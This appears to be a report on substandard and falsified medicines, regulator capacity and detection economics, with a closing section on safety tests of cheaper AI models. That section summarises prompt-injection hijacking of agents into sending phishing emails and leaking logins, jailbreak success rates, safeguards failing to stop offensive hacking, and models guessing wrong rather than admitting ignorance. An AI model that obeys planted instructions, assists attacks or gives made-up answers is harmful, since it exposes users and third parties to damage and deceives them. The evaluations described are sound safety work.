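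The authorities closed the company and arrested its owner, but the criminal case is still in the courts. In July 2026, a court granted bail to a supplier of the chemical and a sales representative (Pahwa, 2026, *Coldriff Cough Syrup Deaths*). In November, the Supreme Court refused bail to a paediatrician accused of continuing to prescribe the syrup, according to *SC rejects bail plea of doctor accused of prescribing cough syrup* (Hindustan Times, 2026), which reports 26 deaths. In December, a court also refused bail to one of the manufacturers. *MP High Court Denies Bail To Medicine Manufacturer* (Pahwa, 2026) gives the alleged death toll as 30.

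Indian companies whose medicines poisoned customers abroad have suffered less at home. *Killer cough syrups, zero accountability* (Goyal and Raju, 2026) found that Maiden, Marion Biotech and a third company linked to earlier deaths in India had faced no consequences there, and that their businesses were unaffected. Indian authorities did close Maiden's factory in 2022, according to the Gambian minister, but the closure evidently did little lasting damage. This weakens the pressure that reputation puts on companies to sell safe products, because a company can lose one small country's trust and keep selling elsewhere.

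### The heart patients in Lahore

In the winter of 2011–2012, heart patients in Lahore, Pakistan, developed darkened skin, severe infections and bleeding. Their blood contained too few platelets, the cells that help it clot. Some doctors first suspected dengue fever, because it also lowers platelets and had recently spread through the city. But many of the patients had received free medicine from the same hospital, the Punjab Institute of Cardiology.

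A laboratory in London found that one of the medicines, Isotab, contained pyrimethamine, a malaria drug that stops the bone marrow from making blood cells when the dose is too high. *A framework for enhancing pharmaceutical integrity and patient safety* reports 664 cases and about 50 mg of pyrimethamine in each tablet. The usual dose for preventing malaria is 25 mg a week, so a patient taking one tablet a day received 14 times that amount. A routine test that measures only the ingredient on the label could easily miss a second drug. Once doctors had identified the poison, they could treat patients with folinic acid, which counteracts it.

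Investigators traced the contamination to a single batch, J093, and WHO issued an alert about it. *Regulatory framework in Pakistan* puts the death toll above 120, while *A qualitative exploration of knowledge, attitudes and practices of hospital pharmacists* puts it above 200. The second paper adds that Pakistan had no established system for reporting harm from medicines at the time. The Supreme Court ordered the government to create an independent drug regulator, which it did in 2012.

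### Weak medicines

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 children with severe malaria each year and 100 of them die. If 50 receive a weak drug that doubles their risk of death from 10% to 20%, five more children die. The yearly total typically varies by about nine in either direction by chance, so nobody would notice the extra five. Staff would be much more likely to notice five children with sudden kidney failure, because such cases are rare there.

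A weak medicine is easier to notice when it treats a condition that was already under control. *Substandard and Falsified Medicines, Regulatory Capacity and Public Health* describes how falsified phenobarbital, an epilepsy drug, led to uncontrolled seizures and deaths in Guinea-Bissau and Nigeria. If a patient's seizures return soon after he opens a new box, he has reason to suspect the tablets. It is harder to suspect the medicine when a child has a new infection, because there is no earlier period of successful treatment to compare with.

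Investigators sometimes discover weak medicine while studying an epidemic for other reasons. After a malaria epidemic in Pakistan in 2003, they found antimalarial tablets that contained too much of the active ingredient but did not dissolve properly. Testing only for too little active ingredient would have missed this defect.

Researchers estimate the deaths from weak medicines by multiplying three numbers:

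**deaths = patients treated × share who get bad medicine × extra risk of death from bad medicine**

If a million children take a medicine, 10% of the courses are bad, and a bad course raises the risk of death by one percentage point, the model's estimate is 1,000 deaths. If a bad course raises the risk by five points, the estimate is 5,000. Surveys of medicine quality can supply the share of bad courses, but the added risk of death is hard to measure because researchers can't ethically give sick children weak drugs to find out.

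Renschler and colleagues estimated in *Estimated Under-Five Deaths Associated with Poor-Quality Antimalarials in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2015) that these drugs were associated with 122,350 deaths of children under five in 39 countries in 2013. Half of their simulations gave totals between about 92,000 and 155,000. They assumed that a child who took a poor-quality antimalarial faced the same risk as one who received no proper treatment. This is reasonable for a tablet with no active ingredient, but too pessimistic for one with 85% of the right dose.

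WHO published two further estimates in 2017. The University of Edinburgh estimated that bad antibiotics kill 72,000 to 169,000 children with pneumonia each year, if one in ten antibiotics is bad. The lower figure applies if the bad ones still work to some extent, and the higher one if they don't work at all. The London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine estimated that bad antimalarials cause 116,000 deaths a year in sub-Saharan Africa, with a range of 64,000 to 158,000.

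In *The Economic Impact of Substandard and Falsified Antimalarial Medications in Nigeria*, Beargie and colleagues (2019) used a more detailed model that simulated individual children as they fell ill and sought treatment. They estimated 12,300 deaths a year from these drugs in Nigeria. The country has about a quarter of Africa's malaria deaths, so a crude extrapolation gives around 50,000 for the continent, less than half of Renschler and colleagues' figure.

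The definition of a bad medicine could change these results even more. Atukunda and Fitzpatrick's figures for Uganda imply that a model would predict one-fifth as many deaths if it counted only the antimalarials likely to be medically ineffective, rather than all those that differed from a good sample. The true number of deaths is probably at least tens of thousands a year, far more than the syrups caused, but nobody can identify the individual patients.

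### Drug resistance

A full dose of an antibiotic can kill bacteria that have a little natural resistance. A weak dose may kill only the most vulnerable bacteria, leaving the more resistant ones with less competition. The survivors multiply, and the patient can pass them on to people who never took the medicine.

Laboratory work supports part of this account. In *Evolution of Rifampin Resistance in Escherichia coli and Mycobacterium smegmatis Due to Substandard Drugs*, Weinstein and Zaman (2019) exposed bacteria to a substance that forms when the tuberculosis drug rifampicin degrades. The bacteria became resistant to rifampicin itself as well. The experiment shows that a degraded medicine can lead to resistance, but it did not measure how often this happens in patients.

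*Global Burden of Bacterial Antimicrobial Resistance in 2019* (Murray et al., 2022) estimated that resistant bacteria directly caused 1.27 million deaths that year. There is no reliable estimate of how many of these deaths were due to weak medicines. Unnecessary prescriptions, unfinished courses and poor hygiene also spread resistance, and a resistant infection carries no trace of the tablet that helped to create it, so the maker of a weak medicine has almost no chance of being caught.

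### Breast implants and oxygen monitors

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. It sold implants to roughly 300,000 or more women in about 65 countries. Surgeons in France noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often, and in March 2010 French inspectors found the unapproved silicone at the factory. The company had used it for most of a decade. PIP went bankrupt that year, and a court later sentenced its founder to four years in prison for fraud.

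The fraud lasted partly because every brand of implant sometimes ruptures. Bruce Keogh's review for the UK government (2012) estimated that 15% to 30% of PIP implants failed within ten years, compared with 10% to 14% of other brands. A surgeon who saw a few ruptures could reasonably blame bad luck, an injury or his own technique. Many ruptures cause no symptoms, so the patient doesn't return. A national register could have revealed the difference by combining many surgeons' results, but most countries didn't have one.

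An inaccurate pulse oximeter can be even harder to detect. The device clips onto a finger and shines light through it to estimate the blood's oxygen level. Clinics in poor countries use the reading to decide which children with pneumonia need oxygen. *The Accuracy of 6 Inexpensive Pulse Oximeters Not Cleared by the Food and Drug Administration* (Lipnick et al., 2016) tested cheap models on healthy volunteers with deliberately lowered blood oxygen. Some models were highly inaccurate, while others did about as well as expensive ones. A clinic could therefore save money safely if it knew which cheap model to buy.

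If a pulse oximeter shows 94% when a child's true oxygen saturation is 86%, a nurse may send the child home without the oxygen they need. If the child dies, the family and the clinic will probably blame pneumonia. When a reading is obviously wrong, the nurse may blame herself, because cold fingers, movement and a badly placed clip also cause errors. A blood test would reveal the fault, but many small clinics can't do one.

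Even well-equipped hospitals can overlook such errors. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with blood tests in US patients. When the oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96%, the blood test showed dangerously low oxygen 11.7% of the time in Black patients and 3.6% in White patients. Hospitals had used oximeters for decades, but doctors could see the error only by comparing many pairs of measurements. This matters for African clinics where most patients have dark skin.

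### What makes harm visible

| Case | Time until harm | Symptom | Where the patients were | Could investigators trace the product? | Who found the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syrups in The Gambia | Days | Rare: no urine | Mostly at one hospital | Yes, to one manufacturer | Foreign laboratories |
| Isotab in Lahore | Probably days or weeks | Unusual, but similar to dengue | Mostly from one hospital | Yes, to one batch | A foreign laboratory |
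| Weak antimalarials | Days | Same as severe malaria | Scattered | Rarely | Usually nobody |
| PIP implants | Years | Common to all implants | About 65 countries | Yes, to one manufacturer | Surgeons, then inspectors |
| Inaccurate oximeters | Hours or days | Same as severe pneumonia | Scattered | Yes, if someone suspects the device | Researchers |

Even harm that appears quickly can go unnoticed. A weak antimalarial can kill within days, but doctors may blame the malaria. For doctors to suspect something other than the disease, the symptom must be rare enough to stand out, and enough cases must reach the same doctors. The Gambia's small size probably helped, because its worst cases went to one teaching hospital. If the same children had been spread across 50 hospitals in a larger country, each hospital might have seen only one or two.

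A label or batch number is useful only if someone has kept it. Bastani and colleagues found that only 14 of 26 Gambian caregivers could name the manufacturer of any medicine their child had taken. Without a batch number, a government may have to ban every syrup, as Indonesia did, which deprives other children of good medicine. Laboratories also need to know what to test for, and countries without a laboratory lose time sending samples abroad. Routine sampling can catch bad products before anyone falls ill, but it depends on the same laboratories.

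A manufacturer who wants to cut costs therefore takes a smaller risk by using too little of an active ingredient than by using a poisonous solvent. Buyers have to pay a higher price to keep a seller honest when he is less likely to be caught, so relying on reputation alone costs them the most for failures that patients and doctors are least likely to notice.

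## How do regulators find failures, and what does that take?

A regulator can catch failures that patients and doctors would never notice. It decides which medicines companies may sell, inspects factories, tests samples, collects reports of harm, recalls bad products and punishes sellers. Each task catches only some failures. Most African regulators have too few people to do all of this well, so they increasingly share the work.

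### Authorising products

Before a company can sell a medicine, the regulator reviews the company's evidence on what the medicine contains, how the factory makes it and how well it works. The review catches medicines whose makers never tested them properly, but not a factory that later switches to a cheaper ingredient or a criminal who copies the box.

Pre-market review also fails if sellers can avoid it. Africanews' *Four Indian medicines responsible for 70 child deaths in Gambia* (2023) reports that a presidential inquiry found nobody had registered the four syrups that poisoned children in The Gambia before they entered the country. The regulator used a "listing" system instead. According to Malagen's *AKI Tragedy Exposed*, this system required importers to provide only basic information about the supplier and the medicines. A full review might not have been enough either, since Indonesia's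 regulator approved a syrup without requiring a test for the poison later found in it.

### Inspecting factories

Inspectors check whether a factory can make a medicine properly every time. They look at its staff, premises, materials, records and quality control, so they may discover, before a bad batch reaches anyone, that a company doesn't test its solvents. They miss whatever changes after they leave, and they never inspect counterfeiters' workshops.

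*Performance analysis of EAC joint GMP inspections (2016–2022)* (Mashingia, Aineplan and colleagues, 2025) examines the records of seven East African regulators that inspect factories together. Of the 37 factories in the records, 24 received a certificate and three failed. Five had not submitted the required plan for fixing their faults, including two whose plans had been outstanding since 2016. Two more were at later stages of the process, and the last three had not yet been inspected. The pass rate was 71% excluding those three.

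A typical visit lasted three days and a certificate lasts three years, so inspectors see the factory on about one day in 365. They also arrange the visit with the company in advance, which gives a careless manufacturer time to tidy up.

### How many samples are enough?

Testing medicines from shops can catch problems that arise after registration and inspection, including fakes and damage from poor storage. How much it catches depends on the number of samples. If 5% of packs are bad, a randomly chosen pack has a 95% chance of being good, and 30 packs are all good with a probability of 0.95 multiplied by itself 30 times, or 21%. The regulator therefore has a 79% chance of finding at least one bad pack. If a share *f* of packs is bad and the regulator tests *n* of them, the general formula is:

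**chance of finding at least one bad pack = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

| Share of packs that are bad | Chance with 30 samples | Chance with 100 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 99.4% | 59 |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of packs a regulator must test to be 95% sure of finding a bad one is about three divided by the share of packs that are bad. Proving that a medicine is almost always good is therefore expensive, but one accurate test is enough to catch a manufacturer that skimps on every pack. A regulator that can afford 300 tests would catch more habitual cheats by testing one pack from each of 300 products than by testing 300 packs of one product.

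The formula is valid only if each pack is contaminated independently, but contamination usually affects a whole batch. If one batch in 20 is bad and an inspector takes all 30 packs from the same batch, the chance of finding the problem is 5%, not 79%. Samples should therefore come from many batches and shops.

Testing imports can stop a bad batch before it reaches shops. After the poisonings, The Gambia began requiring document checks, physical inspections and laboratory tests before medicines are shipped there, according to Fortune India. This relies on a laboratory in another country, whose staff must know which poisons to look for.

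### Field kits, laboratories and text messages

A regulator can test more medicines on the same budget by using a portable kit. The best-known kit, the Minilab, uses thin-layer chromatography. The tester dissolves a tablet and puts a drop on a coated plate, next to a drop from a tablet known to be good. A liquid then carries both drops up the plate. The distance a spot travels identifies the ingredient, and its size and colour show roughly how much there is.

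Bate, Jin and colleagues (2014), in *Poor Quality Drugs and Global Trade*, used this kit to test 1,470 antibiotics and tuberculosis medicines labelled as made in India. It was the best method they could afford for so many samples. Of these, 10.9% failed, with 103 samples containing less than 80% of the right ingredient and 57 containing none.

A full laboratory can measure the dose precisely, check whether a tablet dissolves and test for impurities. The kit detects only larger shortfalls in dose and could miss a poison.

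A cheaper, less accurate test can find more bad medicine for the same money. Suppose a regulator can afford either 30 laboratory tests or 100 field tests, and the field test catches only 60% of bad packs. If 5% of packs are bad, each field test has a 3% chance of finding one, so 100 field tests have a 95% chance of finding at least one, compared with 79% for 30 laboratory tests. The best plan is usually to screen many samples with the field test, then send the suspicious ones to a laboratory, along with some that passed, to check what the field test misses.

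Nigeria's regulator also lets patients check some medicines themselves. The buyer scratches a panel on the pack to reveal a code, texts it in and receives a reply confirming whether it is valid. This can catch a counterfeiter who invents codes, and the system can flag a code that many people send in. But the check only confirms where the pack came from, so the code is still valid if a genuine manufacturer uses too little of the active ingredient. Of the 160 failures that Bate and colleagues found, only the 57 samples with no active ingredient were likely to have been made by counterfeiters, so even if every buyer had checked a code, the system would probably have caught only about a third of the bad samples.

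### Reports of harm, recalls and punishment

Doctors' reports can reveal a failure that every earlier check missed, but they work best for sudden and unusual injuries, and they can come very late. Bate and colleagues cite Niger, which discovered in 1995, after more than 2,500 people had died, that tens of thousands of doses of meningitis vaccine were fake.

A regulator that finds a dangerous product still has to get it off the shelves. *From courts to markets* (Chatterjee, Mohapatra and Estay, 2022) examined how well this worked in India, using sales data covering 750,000 pharmacists and chemists. Between 2007 and 2013, sales of banned medicines generally fell after the bans, but some pharmacies kept selling them. The paper puts the infringement rate at about 5%. Banned drugs were more likely to stay on sale if they were popular or if their makers already had a presence in that part of the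 market.

Richer regions sold more of the banned medicines than poorer ones, so poverty alone doesn't explain the violations. Chatterjee and colleagues contrast their 5% with an estimate that 13% of medicines in low- and middle-income countries are substandard. But the two figures measure different things, because a banned medicine can contain exactly what its label states. The 5% shows that most sellers obeyed the bans, but it is weak evidence about the quality of other medicines.

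Punishment can deter the next offender, but it is often slow, especially across borders. In February 2023, an Indian court convicted two executives of Maiden, which made the Gambian syrups, of exporting substandard drugs to Vietnam about a decade earlier, according to the Pulitzer Center. An importing country can act faster by closing its own market. Bate and colleagues report that in 2008 Nigeria barred 22 Indian companies from exporting to it. Losing a bigger market costs a company more, so the threat of a ban is a stronger deterrent from Nigeria than from The Gambia.

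### WHO's four maturity levels

WHO rates national regulators with its Global Benchmarking Tool, which covers the tasks above as well as licensing and the oversight of clinical trials. At level 1, a country has only some parts of a regulatory system. At level 2, it performs some of the essential tasks, often only in response to problems. At level 3, the system is stable and its parts work together, and at level 4, it is advanced and keeps improving.

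In August 2026, Mozambique became the tenth African country to reach level 3, according to a WHO statement in WebWire's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*. The others are Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. The ten are fewer than one in five of the African Union's 55 members, but the number is rising quickly. The WHO Regional Office for Africa (2025) counted two in 2018 and seven in 2025, though its region does not include every African country. Almost all the regulators in that region had assessed themselves, but WHO had formally assessed only 15.

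A country's rating may not cover all its products. South Africa's level 3 rating is for vaccines, according to its regulator, SAHPRA (2026). The rating also measures the regulator's systems, not the quality of what shops sell. Nigeria is on the list, yet a quarter of the medicines that Montás and colleagues bought there in 2022 failed their tests.

### Staff and money

Mashingia and colleagues list the staff of the East African regulators and the number of factory inspection requests that some of the regulators received in 2023–2024.

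| Country | Population (millions) | Staff | Factory inspectors | Inspection requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania (mainland regulator) | 61.7 | 350 | 92 | 230 |
| Uganda | 50 | 400 | 37 | 337 |
| Kenya | 55.7 | 195 | 31 | Not given |
| South Sudan | 13 | 40 | 3 | 15 |
| Burundi | 13 | 33 | 2 | 0 |

Tanzania, which is at level 3, has about twice as many regulatory staff per resident as Burundi. But the work doesn't shrink in proportion to the population, because a small country may import medicines from as many factories as a large one. A joint inspection of a foreign factory can take three inspectors, which is more than Burundi has.

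Small regulators also earn less. Uganda charges foreign factories at least $5,000 for an inspection, so its 337 requests would bring in at least $1.7 million or so if every company paid. Burundi had no requests, so it earned no inspection fees from foreign factories.

Even Africa's better-funded regulators are short of money. South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, had a total budget of 358 million rand (about $24 million) in 2021–22, according to Medical Brief's *SAHPRA appeals for a bigger budget to fill key vacancies*. That is about 40 cents per resident, and just over half of the budget went on pay. The treasury had cut its contribution by 8% to 146 million rand. In 2021, SAHPRA told parliament that it needed 500 staff and had 290. A few years later it had 313, Medical Brief reports, and its chief executive warned that depending entirely on industry for money would be risky. After another cut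 in 2023/24, SAHPRA hired fewer people and met 68% of its annual targets (SAHPRA, 2024).

Liberia has not reached level 3 yet. A senator who toured its regulator's offices and laboratory in June 2025 called their condition "embarrassing", according to allAfrica's *Senate Health Chair Vows LMHRA Reform After 'Embarrassing' Lab Visit*. That November, the regulator signed a $9 million deal with a private company for a new laboratory, according to allAfrica's *LMHRA, Qms Sign U.S.$9m Deal to Modernize Liberia's Quality Control Lab*. The laboratory will cost more than a third of South Africa's regulator's total spending in 2021–22.

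### Sharing the work

A small regulator can use another regulator's assessment to reach its own decision, a practice called reliance, instead of repeating every check itself. WHO's published list of authorities that meet its highest standards had grown to 39 agencies by August 2025 (WHO, 2025). East African regulators also use reliance for factories. If a trusted authority has already certified a factory, two inspectors can review the documents in 14 days without travelling.

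Relying on a foreign regulator works only if it checked the same product that the importing country receives. A regulator may inspect medicines made for export much less carefully than those its own citizens take. The company that imported the syrups into The Gambia relied on an Indian certificate, which did not protect anyone. A country that relies on another's assessment therefore still needs to sample what arrives.

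Regulators can also assess a medicine together. The median time for a joint assessment in East Africa fell from 553 days in 2015 to 259 in 2023, according to a review cited in allAfrica's *African Medicines Agency Names Expert Committees to Strengthen Drug Regulation* (2026). But a joint assessment ends in a recommendation, and each country must then make its own decision. Mashingia and colleagues cite an analysis covering 2018 to 2021 in which this step took longer than its 116-day target.

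The joint inspections also serve as training, because an inspector from a weaker regulator usually travels with two from experienced regulators. Companies have become quicker to respond. In 2018, the median factory took 135 days to send its plan for fixing faults, against a limit of 90. By 2022, it took 49.

The African Medicines Agency, based in Rwanda, is meant to extend this cooperation to the whole continent. In October 2026, it set up seven expert committees, covering subjects such as inspections, laboratories and the safety of medicines already on sale. By then, 34 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified its treaty, according to allAfrica's *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty* (2026). The agency can spare countries from repeating each other's product reviews. But national regulators still make the decisions, so a country that can't enforce its own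 rules will gain less from the agency's advice.

### Medical devices get less attention

Regulation of medical devices lags well behind that of medicines and vaccines. In 2014, the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, named devices as an example of the least developed areas of regulation, according to WHO's *WLA policy draft second edition*. WHO did not publish its first list of device regulators that other countries can rely on until July 2026. That list has 12 members, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators*. The equivalent interim list for medicines and vaccines, WHO's *List of transitional WLAs*, names 56 national regulators and the European Union's. Some of the gap may come from how the two lists count European countries, but it is too large for that to explain all of it if other regions are equally well covered.

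Devices also need different tests from medicines. A chemist can measure the dose in a tablet, but checking a pulse oximeter takes blood tests from many people. A country that has just built a medicines laboratory still can't check oximeters this way. WHO's own vetting, called prequalification, may fill some of the gap. WHO (2026) extended it in September 2026 to more devices, including contraceptives and tools for tuberculosis screening.

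### Do sellers respond to oversight?

The 1,470 Indian-labelled drug samples give some evidence that sellers behave worse where they are less likely to be caught. Covert shoppers bought 956 of them in India, 430 in Africa and 84 in five middle-income countries elsewhere. Some results had appeared in the researchers' earlier studies, but this paper was the first to compare the same manufacturers' drugs across countries.

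Among samples of medicines registered with the local regulator, pass rates varied little by where the shoppers bought them, ranging from 91.9% to 94.4% across Africa, India and the other five countries. Among unregistered samples, 67.8% passed in India but fewer than half did in Africa. The very few from the other five countries all passed. The gap between Africa and India remained when Bate and colleagues compared samples of the same drug with the same manufacturer's name on the label.

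Most of the failed unregistered samples in Africa contained some of the right ingredient, but too little. Bate and colleagues argue that this points to the manufacturers rather than counterfeiters. A counterfeiter would save more by leaving the ingredient out, and earn more by copying a registered product, which sells for a higher price. Poor storage seems a less likely explanation because Africa is no hotter or more humid than India. In an earlier study, ciprofloxacin approved by a strict regulator always passed if it contained any of the right ingredient, even in Africa. The researchers conclude that some Indian companies probably send weaker drugs to countries with weaker oversight.

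The researchers call this an intelligent guess, because they couldn't trace the samples back to the factories. Income may explain the pattern instead. Once they accounted for each country's income, literacy, price controls and legal conditions, the gap between Africa and India was close to zero, and income explained more of it than any other factor. Companies may send weaker drugs to Africa because customers there can't pay for better ones, or because poorer countries have weaker regulators. The data can't separate these explanations well, but they do fit the reputation model, in which a seller has less reason to be honest when cheating is less likely to be detected. A seller also has less reason to be honest if it has no registration to lose.

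### Can strict rules price poor patients out?

Strict rules raise costs, so some patients may go without treatment. Suppose 1,000 patients buy an antibiotic and 20% of the courses are bad, so 800 patients get good medicine. A new rule removes every bad course but raises the price by 10%, about as much as Chile's testing requirement did. If 100 patients stop buying, 900 get good medicine, 100 more than before. The rule reduces the number who get good medicine only if more than 200 stop buying.

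Economists measure this response by the price elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. If 200 of 1,000 customers stop buying after a 10% price rise, the elasticity is −2. If only 2% of the courses had been bad, the rule would do more harm than good once more than 20 patients stopped buying, which is an elasticity of −0.2 for the same price rise. Strict rules are therefore easiest to justify where bad medicine is common. The calculation counts every bad course as useless, so it overstates the rule's benefit if many still work and understates it if some are poisonous. It also treats all patients alike, although the poorest will usually stop buying first.

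*It is very difficult in this business* (Hampshire, Mariwah and colleagues, 2022) discusses whether rules on medicine quality should depend on what people can afford. It quotes a reply from Raffaella Ravinetto and colleagues, who argue that governments have a duty to apply the best quality checks possible, because unchecked medicine exposes patients to harm. They would allow only temporary exceptions, in exceptional circumstances and after a proper risk assessment. The Global Fund similarly makes a temporary exception for medicines with no fully approved supplier.

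Ravinetto and colleagues want an international group of experts to oversee such exceptions. Hampshire and colleagues, who spent 18 months doing fieldwork in Ghana, doubt that this fits how people there make decisions. When official supplies ran out, regional medical stores bought from the open market with fewer checks. Inspectors and shopkeepers had to weigh the rules against patients' immediate needs, often quickly and with little information. If a regulator can't supply enough approved medicine or check the alternatives, a strict rule may leave inspectors and shopkeepers to decide the exceptions themselves.

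Governments can reduce the conflict by making it cheaper to comply. At a workshop in Ethiopia in October 2026, African experts called for shared regional centres to test whether generic drugs work like the originals, since manufacturers now pay for expensive tests abroad. They also proposed phasing in the rules for older products according to risk, as Xinhua's *Harmonized regulatory frameworks urged in Africa to advance pharmaceutical self-reliance* (2026) reports.

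Inspection fees are another cost that countries could share. Even when three inspectors visit a factory on behalf of all seven East African regulators, the company has to pay each regulator's fee. At the rates that Mashingia and colleagues list, those fees would add up to $40,000 for an Asian factory. This fixed cost is hardest on small manufacturers. A single shared fee would help them without lowering the standard, but the regulators would lose money they need to pay their inspectors.

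## Are cheaper AI models less safe, and can a buyer see the difference?

Government institutes in the United States and Britain have begun to publish tests of some cheaper AI models. In these tests, cheap Chinese open-weight models have usually been easier to misuse than the leading American models. The size of the gap depends on the kind of danger, and price is a poor guide to its size. Buyers can't repeat most of the tests, and the people who publish results often have a stake in them.

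### What the government tests found

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the US Commerce Department, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. Some tests used agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those running on leading US models to follow an attacker's planted instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away login details.

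CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. With it, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

A self-interested buyer has more reason to care about the hijacking result than the jailbreak result, since the misuse that jailbreaks allow mostly harms other people. Suppose one attack a year reaches a shop's agent, with a 3% chance of succeeding against the safer model and a 36% chance against the other. If a successful attack costs the shop $500, the safer model is worth up to $165 more a year to an owner who believes the test.

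GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, resisted hijacking much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against it. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models.

In tests of its safeguards against misuse, GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even with a public jailbreak. But when nobody stated a criminal purpose, it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten, so the result is better evidence against frequent refusals than against occasional ones.

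GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI measured how readily and fully the models answered, but didn't check whether the answers were correct. The result therefore shows that GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards than the US models, but not how much its answers would help a criminal.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares the hacking ability of two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with that of closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated computer networks. The two generally performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The study didn't score safeguards, but they barely hindered the testers.

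The two institutes also tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking tasks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

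The US models were better at hacking than Kimi K3, but the testers had switched off the outer filters that protect the public versions. The scores measure what the models can do, which may be far more than an ordinary customer can get from them. A buyer who took a high hacking score as a sign of an unsafe product could easily choose the less safe one.

### Does a higher price buy more safety?

Among the models that both institutes tested, the expensive ones resisted attacks better. UK AISI estimated that a long hacking run cost about $85 on Claude Opus 4.6, from the US company Anthropic, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. In CAISI's tests, the closed US models were the hardest to hijack, followed by GLM-5.2 and then the other open-weight models. But a handful of models from a few companies is too small a sample to conclude that more expensive models are generally safer.

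Leading US companies also sell small, cheap models. In the 2025 tests, one US model performed similarly to DeepSeek's best model and cost 35% less on average. NIST gives the 8% jailbreak figure for the US models as a group, so the figure doesn't show how safe that cheaper model was.

In a later comparison, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% less to 41% more. The difference varies partly because sellers charge different prices for the text a model reads and the text it writes. At the list prices CAISI used, a job that reads a million tokens and writes 200,000 costs $2.44 on DeepSeek V4 Pro and $1.65 on GPT-5.4 mini. A job that reads 200,000 and writes a million costs $3.83 on DeepSeek V4 Pro and $4.65 on GPT-5.4 mini. A buyer with little money may therefore find an American model cheaper than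 a Chinese one, but would also need to know about the two models' safeguards, which CAISI did not compare.

Leading companies' models also differ greatly in reliability. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. The firm published the rates below in October and November 2026, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. The last column is based on the assumption that each model can't correctly answer 40 out of 100 questions.

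| Model | Developer | Share guessed | Wrong answers per 40 unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% | 2 |

A clinic that asks about drug doses would care a lot about this difference. But the rates don't show how many facts each model knows, so a model that guesses more often could still give fewer wrong answers overall. The firm also ran the models at different effort settings, which may account for some of the gap.

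Safety ratings of whole companies don't divide neatly by price or country either. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, rated eight developers on their safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) describes a substantial gap between the top three (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and the other five. Three of those five are Chinese, but the other two, xAI and Meta, are well-funded American companies.

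A cheap model can also do well. *The Chinese AI Surge* (Kerravala, 2025) reports an analysis in which one Chinese open model matched or beat Claude and GPT models on safety. GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking makes that result more plausible, although GLM-5.2 did not match the US models on every measure.

### Why cheap models are cheap

A low price probably doesn't signal that a model is unsafe, because skipped safety work is unlikely to be the main reason for the price. House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that leading Chinese developers run at heavy losses, with help from state investment funds and subsidised computing. The report also accuses major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy abilities from American models, which would save them research costs. The committees want to build up American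 alternatives, so they have an interest in showing that Chinese prices are artificial. If they are right about the subsidies, these lower the price without making the models less safe.

A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model also doesn't have to recover the cost of developing it, so its price can be close to the cost of running the computers.

Safety work can cost very little per token for a popular model. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed about 33.6 trillion tokens in a week on a single platform. If a developer spent $50 million on safety and its model kept up that volume for a year, the cost would be about 3 cents per million tokens, not counting the running cost of filters and monitoring.

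The same $50 million programme could be unaffordable for a smaller developer. It would have taken almost half of Z.ai's 2025 revenue, which CAISI puts at $105 million. Open-weight developers may also earn nothing when other companies host their models, whereas a large closed developer can spread the cost over customers who all pay it directly.

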